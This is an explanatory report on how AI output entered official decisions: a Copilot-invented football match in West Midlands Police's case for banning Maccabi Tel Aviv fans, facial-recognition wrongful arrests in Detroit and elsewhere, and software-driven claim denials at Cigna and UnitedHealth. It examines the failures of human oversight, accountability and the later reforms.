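On 1 October, an officer held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's November 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam, which had led to serious disorder. Nobody recorded the call. The officer turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the originals away. After the call, and after reading several official Dutch reports, the force turned against admitting away fans.

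On 7 October, the silver commander, who planned the operation, briefed the advisory group orally. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed a recording of the meeting in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) and was satisfied that the commander's briefing "wasn't materially inaccurate". He noted that another officer had introduced one discrepancy about how many Palestinian flags had been burning in Amsterdam.

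The next day the gold commander, who set the strategy, wrote to the group's chair recommending a review of whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale", because there had been "challenge" to the proposal. The gold commander replied in a letter of 10 October that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that people had ended up in the river, and that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the questionable information in this letter came from an AI search.

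On 16 October, other officers gave the group a second oral briefing. It covered protests against Israeli teams elsewhere in Europe as well as the concerns of local communities. Cooke found that this briefing did not repeat the letter's errors or lack of balance. At that meeting the group confirmed its advice that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa later that day.

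The ban caused an outcry, and the Prime Minister publicly called it the wrong decision. The gold commander asked for another meeting, and the chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing so that the group could reconsider the ban. The silver commander wrote the report, officers at the force's most senior level approved it, and the group received it at its 24 October meeting. In this report, eight days after the decision, the police cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United. The inspectorate compared the report with Dutch records and what the Dutch commanders told its inspectors.

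| Claim in the report of 24 October | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in the UK on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
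| Between 500 and 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver; attackers also damaged other vehicles |
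| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Later accounts often blur the order of events. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* treats the invented match as part of the case for the original ban. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, has also said that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision" to exclude the fans. The group had already made that decision on 16 October, so the briefing can only have supported its reconsideration.

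### How much the AI contributed

The West Ham match cannot have caused the decision of 16 October, because the police had not yet mentioned it to the group. It probably made little practical difference afterwards. In the week the group reconsidered the ban, Maccabi announced that it would refuse away tickets even if the ban were lifted, as TRT World's *Israel's Maccabi Tel Aviv to decline away tickets after Aston Villa's ban on its fans* reported.

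The letter of 10 October is more important because it reached the chair six days before the decision and answered a direct request for better reasons. But the committee's evidence about the AI search is confidential, and its report does not identify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot. The figure of 2,000 officers probably did not, since it matches the force's own record of the call with the Dutch. The claims about the river and Muslim communities might have come from Copilot, from a misunderstanding on the call, or from an officer's loose summary of both.

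Cooke's letter connects Copilot only with the West Ham match. It dates from January 2026, more than five weeks before the committee published its report, and Cooke warned that new evidence might change his views, so the two accounts are compatible on this point. They are harder to reconcile on the oral briefings. The committee found that on 7 October the police told the group that Jewish community groups were among those worried about the match. The force had consulted only the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish organisation whose representative had warned that he did not speak for local Jews. Cooke criticised the failure to consult local Jews but did not treat the police's statement as a material inaccuracy in the briefing. Neither inquiry attributes the statement to AI.

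There is good reason to doubt that Copilot gave the police the idea of a ban. On 8 October, the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, told the Home Office that the group's working assumption was that there would be no away fans. The chair's message of 9 October already refers to the force's preference for excluding them. According to Cooke, the force changed its position after the Dutch call and the official reports. But the published accounts do not give the date of the AI search behind the letter. If someone ran it in the first days of October, its results could have influenced the recommendation as well as the defence of it. Cooke thought the commanders would have had the errors in the written documents in mind when they settled on their preferred option.

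The search's influence is also hard to dismiss because Copilot supplied claims about Amsterdam, which a review by the Football Policing Unit described as the "tipping point" in the force's thinking. A weak reply to the chair on 10 October might have led the group to press harder, but the group might equally have accepted the recommendation because the police argued for it so strongly in person. At most, the evidence supports the view that AI output may have strengthened a recommendation that the police had reached for other reasons. It certainly added a false claim to the case they made afterwards.

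People also made errors without any known help from Copilot. The former chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The force had also assessed official Dutch reports that contradicted its claims about the canal and injured officers. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, and the committee agreed. The police had formed a view of Maccabi's fans and gave too much weight to whatever supported it, much as participants in the Dutch teacher experiments accepted predictions that matched a stereotype. Someone with that view would have found nothing odd in a search result about trouble at an earlier match.

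Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, told the Commons that the police had also failed to tell the group about intelligence that some local people were threatening to arm themselves against the visitors (Hansard, *Home Affairs Committee*, 2026). An accurate search tool would not have corrected that omission or removed the councillors who sat on the group after campaigning against the match. The committee could not say with confidence whether politics had influenced the decision. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated it.

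### How the separation broke down

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have served as a verifier, but Cooke found that some of the material in the 24 October report had never passed through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The silver commander, who had already argued for the ban, compiled the evidence for it. The benefits office would do much the same if it asked the caseworker who refused the warehouse worker's claim to assemble the file for his appeal.

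The people who relied on Copilot's output also did not know that it had been used. Bradley told the Commons that the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it. The committee saw evidence that nobody had initially told Guildford or his assistant chief constable that a member of the force had used the tool. Neither inquiry reports that anyone told the advisory group. The search result therefore went from candidate evidence to having the authority of a police report as it moved up the force, although nobody had verified it. The officers who approved the document could not treat the AI output with extra suspicion because they did not know it was there.

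They should still have caught the false claim about a West Ham match, which was unusually easy to check because it concerned a past event rather than how a crowd would behave. Hansard records Bradley asking why nobody telephoned the Metropolitan Police, who cover West Ham's ground, to ask how the match had gone. One call would have shown that there had been no match. Difficulty seems to have had little to do with the failure. Several people handled the claim, and each could suppose that someone else had confirmed it.

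The advisory group was the last safeguard, and the two inquiries reached different conclusions about it. The committee thought the group had not challenged the police enough, especially since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke put more of the blame on the police. He thought their strong language, and the unusual number and seniority of the officers who attended, gave members "little or no option but to accept" that excluding the fans was the only way to protect the public.

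Both judgements can be right. Members could have read the Amsterdam mayor's account of the disorder or the Dutch justice inspectorate's report of May 2025. But a council official who wrongly rejects a police warning of violence will have to explain why she thought she knew better. The committee concluded that these groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive when a safety question has wider political consequences. The group kept its formal power to reject the evidence while the police in effect made the decision, which is drift into delegation. It deferred to the police, and would probably have done so even if no one had used Copilot.

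The chair requested a clearer rationale on 9 October and, before the second review, asked that the information be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Both requests went to the force whose evidence was in doubt, and its replies became more emphatic and less accurate. The letter of 10 October gave the Dutch deployment as 2,000 officers, and the report two weeks later gave it as 5,000. Asking a source to justify itself gives it a reason to look for more support, and a search assistant makes support very quick to find. The group needed independent corroboration from Amsterdam or another force.

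After the public reaction, Guildford asked the Football Policing Unit for an outside review of the decision. The unit finished on 21 October, three days before the group met again. Elliott reports in *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa match was wrong* that the reviewers saw no good option but thought the "least worst" was to admit a reduced number of away fans. They also allowed for keeping the ban, subject to talks with the government. Their review shows that experienced officers could assess the same match and lean against a ban.

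### Who answered for it

At first, everyone could assign responsibility to someone else. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees West Midlands Police, wrote to the committee in November 2025 that "accountability and liability" rested with the advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. Guildford had told the Home Secretary on 8 October that the group would decide. The leader of the city council was unhappy with the ban but respected the police's independence and the integrity of their advice. The Home Secretary said that she could not override the force's risk assessment. Accepting all of these positions would create an accountability gap, because the police, who controlled the evidence, would answer for nothing and the group would answer for a decision it had barely controlled.

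The inquiries did not accept them. The committee criticised the group but directed its harshest findings at the police. It also said that Foster had appeared to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. In this case, formal decision authority did not determine who took most of the blame.

Guildford's changing account of where the West Ham claim came from made matters worse for him. On 1 December he told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the claim had come from Copilot. Someone in his force had meanwhile told the inspectorate that it was "an AI hallucination".

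The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, since nobody had briefed him about Copilot before his second appearance. But others in the force knew by then, and he had known since December that MPs were asking about AI. The committee accused him of a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired before the committee reported. His departure followed a series of failures, including the poor consultation and the exaggerated account of Amsterdam, so it cannot be read as a penalty for the AI error alone.

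The Independent Office for Police Conduct began its own investigation in January 2026. On 26 August, the IOPC (2026) announced that it had served conduct notices on Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct, the most serious category, by Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the briefing document, and the senior officer allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The other two officers are under investigation for potential misconduct involving their oversight and a lack of balance or impartiality. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow, and the IOPC had published no outcome by early October 2026.

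A junior employee who typed a query into Copilot could easily have become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the whole affair. That has not happened so far, because the former chief constable faces an equally serious allegation. Much may depend on whether the employee knew the tool was not allowed, which the published findings do not establish. The IOPC has since told police chiefs that staff may commit misconduct unknowingly where AI policies are unclear or badly communicated. In October 2026 it said it was running two investigations into gross misconduct involving AI, but did not name them.

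Microsoft, which develops Copilot, has received little scrutiny. The committee heard no witness from the company, and its conclusions concern the police, the advisory group and the government. The interviewees Cooke names in his January letter come from the police, the council, the Jewish community, the Israeli embassy and the government's adviser on antisemitism. The IOPC investigates police conduct and has no reason to assess a software product. Their published findings do not cover what the staff member typed, whether Copilot linked to a source for the match, or whether it warned that its answer might be wrong.

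This emphasis is defensible. A police force that uses a general-purpose search assistant without authorisation, and then puts an unchecked result into a risk assessment, has made its own mistake. Microsoft could not have known that the answer would affect a decision about public safety. Still, an inquiry that examines only the deployer cannot establish what Copilot displayed, and that matters for prevention. If Copilot had shown a link to a page about a different match, for instance, better training in checking sources might have been enough. If it had invented the match and presented it with no source, the design of the product would deserve more attention.

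### What has changed since

West Midlands Police has said that it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In February 2026, the force's acting chief constable also committed to addressing each of the committee's recommendations. The ban may not prevent such use, since someone used Copilot even though the force had not authorised it. Staff who break a stricter rule will also have more reason to hide what they did.

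The committee's main proposal on evidence concerned the advisory groups. It asked the Cabinet Office, which was already reviewing their guidance, to consider how far a group should have the resources to challenge evidence. It also suggested a way to escalate the rare cases with wider political consequences, and it wanted elected politicians removed from the groups. An advantage of these measures is that they apply to every kind of bad evidence. A group that could check claims about Amsterdam itself might have caught both the inflated number of officers and the false match.

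The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, after a wider inspection of how police forces contribute to these groups. Most of its 37 recommendations concern safety at public events, and Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* identifies a ministerial review of event safety within a year as the largest. Several recommendations concern AI. The report recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI, and that chief constables introduce robust quality checks for any intelligence product or risk assessment prepared with AI's help. It also recommends that the UK Resilience Academy issue revised guidance for advisory groups by the end of 2026, under which members and event organisers would declare any use of AI tools and always have a person verify the output.

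If the report had declared that the sentence about the West Ham match came from Copilot, readers would have known which claim to check first. A record of the source of every other claim could also have exposed the weak account of Amsterdam. Verification is harder to ensure with a rule. At least two people had the chance to question the match before the group saw it, and the force could have called either of them its human reviewer. Police Professional's summary of the recommendations does not specify what a verifier must do. Guidance that required an independent source for each claim, and the name of the person who had consulted it, would at least have made someone look up the fixture.

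## Facial recognition leads and arrests in Detroit

Unlike the advisory group in Birmingham, detectives in Detroit knew that they were using evidence from an AI tool. When a facial recognition search led them to Robert Williams in March 2019, the result came on a form marked "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" in red. It stated that the result was not probable cause, the American standard for an arrest, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Ten months later, officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a theft he had nothing to do with.

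Police forces that use face searches commonly let detectives treat a match as a lead but require other grounds for an arrest. This rule clearly separates evidence from decision on paper, but in practice the separation depends heavily on what counts as other grounds.

### How a search produces a suspect

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of all the photographs in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system lists the highest-scoring photographs in order. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report*, written for Williams's lawyers, explains that a score is one particular algorithm's measure of how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same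 person. No single score counts as a match in every system.

Some systems show only candidates who score above a threshold. The one Michigan State Police used for Williams returned either 243 candidates or none. A fixed-length list can fill up even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, and then every name on it is wrong. Large databases add to the risk, and the one searched for Williams held about 49 million photographs, enough to include some that closely resemble almost anyone, especially if the probe image is blurred.

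### From a blurry still to a warrant

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above with his face in shadow. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped represent Williams, detailed the investigation in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint gives one side's account, but police officials had conceded several of its central points at a public meeting in July 2020.

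A Detroit detective asked for a search, and the State Police ran the image through two algorithms. One ranked an expired driving-licence photo of Williams ninth. The other did not include him in its list of 243. His current licence photo was in the same database but appeared on neither list, and a separate FBI system returned no candidates. King reports that a State Police analyst then picked Williams from the results by eye, while recording that the image was poor and hid features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline. A supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it. The report sent to Detroit named Williams but gave neither his score nor the other candidates, so the detectives could not tell that eight photographs had ranked above his.

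Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and Bussa failed to get one to look at photographs. He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, who worked for the store's security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the video that the police already had. The police told her that facial recognition had produced a suspect. On 30 July, she studied six photographs for seven minutes, with Bussa in the room and a still from the video in front of her, and picked Williams.

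Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. Nobody in his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping department with no investigative experience signed it as supervisor. The county prosecutor's office approved it, and in August a magistrate, who held the decision authority, issued the warrant.

The magistrate could have refused the warrant but had almost none of the facts that would have justified refusing it. According to the request, facial recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams and Johnston had identified him. Bussa did not disclose that Johnston was not an eyewitness, that she knew about the search, or that she had compared the photographs with a still. He also left out the poor quality of the image and the fact that the software had matched an expired licence photo but not the current one. He believed the same thief had stolen from other shops,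 but he did not mention that the police had a number plate from those thefts with no link to Williams.

In September 2019, Detroit adopted a directive that restricted face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The directive would have ruled out the search that led to Williams's warrant, but it did not require anyone to review warrants from earlier searches, and officers arrested him in January 2020. The department later said that only general policies had guided its officers at the time of the arrest, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), but by the complaint's dates, the directive was almost four months old by then.

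Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives questioned him, he held the still beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

James Craig, then the police chief, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Bussa had arranged the line-up and written the request, so he had more control over the outcome than the people Elish describes in her account of the moral crumple zone. But the complaint alleges that he had received no training as a detective, and the department had no policy on face searches when his colleague asked for this one. Williams sued Bussa, the police chief and the city. He did not sue the State Police, whose analyst had chosen him from the list, or the companies that supplied the software. CBS News reported that the city settled for $300,000 without admitting liability. According to Kamani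 (2026), the city also paid Michael Oliver $110,000 in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Bussa had investigated Oliver too, on the basis of a match and a line-up, although Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos and the man in the video had none.

At the July 2020 meeting, Craig and his deputy, James White, said that the September 2019 directive would have prevented Williams's arrest. But it did not stop Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Michigan Public (2025) recounts that police had run petrol-station video through a face search and put her file photo in a line-up, and that the victim had picked it. The directive already said that a match could never be the only basis for an arrest, but the line-up gave police a second basis.

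The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) ended Woodruff's claim against the detective, the only remaining defendant in her lawsuit. The judge found the arrest troubling but said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal. A court may therefore excuse an officer for an arrest that good police policy should forbid.

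### Why a line-up after a search adds so little

Detectives in both cases treated the line-up as a second piece of evidence. It would have been one if they had suspected Williams or Woodruff for some other reason, such as a fingerprint. But the software had chosen each of them, out of millions of people, for looking like the person on camera, so a witness who then picks the same face may only be noticing the same resemblance.

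Police usually choose the other photographs in the line-up, known as fillers, to look something like the suspect. The suspect looks like the culprit, but the fillers resemble the culprit only through their likeness to the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to be the closest match in the set. In the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement*, lawyers call the result a "rigged lineup".

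An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a six-person line-up 70% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who always picks someone will choose him one time in six. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between these two chances, known as the likelihood ratio:

0.70 ÷ (1/6) = 4.2

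The witness's choice makes the odds of guilt 4.2 times as high as they were before. Now suppose that a search chose the innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, and that the witness picks him half the time:

0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4

The same choice by the same witness now raises the odds by less than half.

The final probability also depends on how likely the suspect was to be guilty before the line-up. Craig, the police chief, once guessed that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. If that unmeasured figure were right, 40 of every 1,000 leads would be correct and 960 wrong. With a fair line-up, witnesses would pick 28 guilty suspects and 160 innocent ones, so about 15% of those picked would be guilty. If resemblance raised an innocent suspect's chance of being picked to one in two, witnesses would pick the same 28 guilty suspects but 480 innocent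 ones, and fewer than 6% of those picked would be guilty. More than nine in ten warrants requested on the basis of those identifications would then name an innocent person.

A fair line-up is stronger evidence than this, because real witnesses often decline to choose. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, also written for Williams's lawyers, cites an experiment in which people saw someone for 30 seconds and then looked at ten photographs. When the person's photograph was there, 70% picked it. When it was not, 20.5% picked somebody else. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the ten photographs, about 2% of witnesses would pick each innocent person, and the likelihood ratio would be about 34. If all of those witnesses picked a single look-alike, the ratio would fall by nine-tenths, to 3.4.

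Johnston's line-up was a poor one. She had a still to look at, so she was comparing pictures. In the same experiment, people who could see the person while they chose made a wrong choice 37.8% of the time when that person's photograph was missing. Johnston also knew that the police had a suspect. Kovera describes another study in which students watched a staged act of vandalism and then viewed a line-up without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was present, 78% of students picked someone, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be.

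Police could choose better fillers by taking them from the same list of candidates, so that all six people resembled the culprit. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to recognise a guilty one. It is more reliable to find evidence that has nothing to do with the suspect's face. A witness, detective or supervisor who compares the two photographs again does not provide such evidence.

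### What the 2024 settlement requires

Williams and the city settled in June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the agreement and the two police directives that put it into effect, one on face searches and one on line-ups. Most of their rules correspond to something that went wrong in Williams's case.

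| Rule under the settlement | What happened to Williams |
|---|---|
| Police may not hold a line-up on a match alone; a supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect | Bussa had only the match |
| Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up | Johnston had only seen the video |
| The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and must show them one at a time | Bussa knew and was in the room; Johnston saw six photographs together |
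| Nobody may tell the witness about the face search | The police had told Johnston |
| Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on a match plus a line-up | The request rested on these two things |
| The lead report must go with any warrant request, and police must record the image's flaws and how many other photos of the suspect were in the database | The magistrate heard about none of this |
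| Two commanders must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing | A timekeeping sergeant signed |

The detective also has to document the further investigation that established probable cause. The form has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match and phone records, which could all be independent corroboration. It also has a box for "witness statements", which could include weaker evidence. If only that box is ticked, the commander will have to ask what the witness saw and whether anyone had shown the witness a photograph first.

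A second examiner and a supervisor must confirm each lead before it reaches a detective, much as EU law requires two people to verify some biometric matches. This should catch careless choices, but it would not necessarily have prevented Williams's arrest, since an analyst and a supervisor had both approved his photograph. The requirement for outside evidence is more promising because it does not depend on anyone telling two similar faces apart.

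The agreement also requires new detectives to learn how a face search works and why its result is not an identification, and it requires all officers to study both directives every year. The department had to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a lead from a face search. Where it found no independent evidence, it had to notify the prosecutor. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the whole agreement and the department may not propose weaker rules.

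### Nine searches in 2025

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. In 2020, about 60% of 115 requests produced a possible match.

The police attribute the decline to the settlement's rules, which they put into effect in August 2024. Those rules probably account for much of it, since a detective has less reason to order a search when the result can't support a line-up by itself. But publicity and lawsuits had been building for years, and White, by then the police chief, had already announced in August 2023 that officers would need other evidence against a suspect. Four annual totals aren't enough to separate the effects of these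 causes.

The figures show that Detroit uses the tool less, but they are much weaker evidence that it uses the tool better. The lower share of searches that produce leads is consistent with stricter standards, because examiners must now reject unsuitable images and normally search arrest photos before requesting a search of the state's larger database. With only nine searches, the lower share could also be due to chance.

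The absence of a known wrongful arrest from the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 doesn't prove much either. The police ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, which led to one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, 37 searches would lead to about 0.1 known wrongful arrests, so Detroit could expect none even if its detectives had not changed how they worked.

The audit would be far more informative, because it covers six years of arrests and should show how many of them depended on a match and a line-up. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had completed it, but did not immediately provide findings. The department also said it had no data on how often face searches had led to an arrest or conviction, although its directive calls for an annual evaluation that includes the number of cases in which the technology helped. Even a count from the new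 forms would be useful. Each has a box for a commander to approve or deny the arrest, so the department could calculate how often commanders deny one.

### Arrests under the older warning

Elsewhere, police have continued to arrest people based on a facial recognition match and a visual identification. In April 2025, someone in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car in a grocery store car park. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the only other investigative step anyone has identified was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail and lost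 his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of an earlier case that he would throw a detective out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause. After Richardson's arrest, the sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume the match had been the deciding factor. The trouble with the usual rule is that it is compatible with both statements. In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described another innocent man caught up in an investigation by the same office, an ordeal that cost him $45,000.

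Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, used Clearview AI, a service with billions of photographs from the internet, to search for a woman who had committed bank fraud. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match, and they passed the result to police in neighbouring Fargo. A Fargo detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with her driving-licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Officers in Tennessee arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

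Fargo's police chief told CNN that his officers had taken other steps independent of AI, but it is unclear what they found. He also said that the department's leaders had not known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed its use (Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Leaders in Birmingham also learned too late which tool their staff were relying on.

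Ordinary evidence could have cleared these people. Richardson had time cards, Lipps had bank records, and Williams had been driving home from work. Checking early where the suspect was would have been a small burden compared with months in jail. Detroit's directive lists the "establishment of a timeline" among the acceptable ways to develop evidence, but it doesn't require detectives to look for an alibi.

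Maryland passed legislation on police face searches in 2024. In Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026), a Maryland ACLU lawyer complains that the state still has not specified what further investigation must follow a match. His client, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in a Maryland jail in 2021 after a detective claimed to have confirmed a match by comparing two photographs.

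By June 2026, the ACLU knew of at least 15 people across the United States whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match. This count is a minimum, because a case becomes public only if someone discovers the search and reports it. It is also little help in estimating how often searches go wrong, because nobody knows how many searches police run nationally.

### Whether police should keep the tool

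Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to analyse images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Detroit's police department acknowledges that the technology has problems but considers it useful for finding suspects. The argument against a ban is most persuasive when a camera has filmed a violent stranger and detectives have no other leads. Police could then treat a search result like an anonymous tip, as a reason to make inquiries that may quickly rule the person out. A ban also would not fix line-ups, which misled police long before the software existed. Kovera notes that eyewitnesses were mistaken in 52 of the first 62 American cases in which DNA tests cleared a convicted person.

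The ACLU helped negotiate Detroit's rules and considers them the best in the country, but one of its lawyers, Ramis Wadood, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches "should be zero". He argues that the technology is unreliable, particularly for people with darker skin. Detroit is known to have wrongly arrested three people after facial recognition searches, all of them Black, and all nine searches in 2025 were for Black males. The accuracy objection may weaken with time. Biometric Update points out that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in federal tests, although most still misidentify darker-skinned people more often.

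*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) presents the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is accurate. A perfectly accurate system would let police identify anyone a camera had filmed, and rules about corroboration do not address that danger.

If the only concern is wrongful arrests, Detroit's rules look like a reasonable alternative to a ban, provided that officers follow them. The public still has no good way to check whether they do. A ban in Detroit would have denied investigators one lead in 2025. The case for a ban is much stronger in places like Jacksonville, where police can still arrest someone who merely resembles a suspect after a witness picks them out of a line-up.

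## Health insurance denials signed by doctors

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after a doctor has reviewed it. Software can prepare the refusal, but the doctor holds decision authority. Patients have sued two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made the decisions and that doctors were involved in name only.

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, uses rules to compare the treatment on a bill with a list of accepted diagnoses, and makes no predictions. It reviews treatment that patients have already had, so a wrong denial leaves them with a bill. UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. That care is about to start or is under way, so a wrong denial may send a frail person home too soon.

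### A hundred hours of review

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would accept each one. When a claim paired a test or procedure with an illness not listed for it, the system marked the claim for denial. The claim then went to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who could sign a batch of denials without opening a patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said fifty denials took about ten seconds.

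Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The total is two and a half working weeks for one person:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Five minutes per claim, which is barely enough to open a file and read the latest notes, would have taken 250 times as long:

300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

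A doctor working forty hours a week works about 350 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed more than seventy doctors doing nothing else. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

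Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In its motion to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the 300,000 denials could be a large or a small share of the claims it handled, though that would not change how long the doctors spent on each one.

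Cigna made the important decisions when it edited the list. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve damage test that it had been paying for without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would cause more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. After Cigna added the test, a medical director who signed a batch of these denials was applying a decision that other people had already made.

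Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the work on PxDx, defends this arrangement, saying it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He has a point if the list is sound, since a doctor adds little by confirming that two codes do not match. But a list of codes can't take account of why a particular patient's doctor ordered the test. Two former Cigna doctors also said the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

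The saving depended on skipping the review. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to dispute them. Denying a claim for the nerve test saved about $135. If a regulator had made a doctor properly examine each of those claims, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying them.

### A prediction and the staff who work with it

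UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Since July 2019, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has reviewed UnitedHealth members' stays in skilled nursing facilities. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs, who include the estates of several deceased customers, claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow its "rigid criteria".

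The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more room in any one case. No court has yet decided whether these targets existed or what effect they had.

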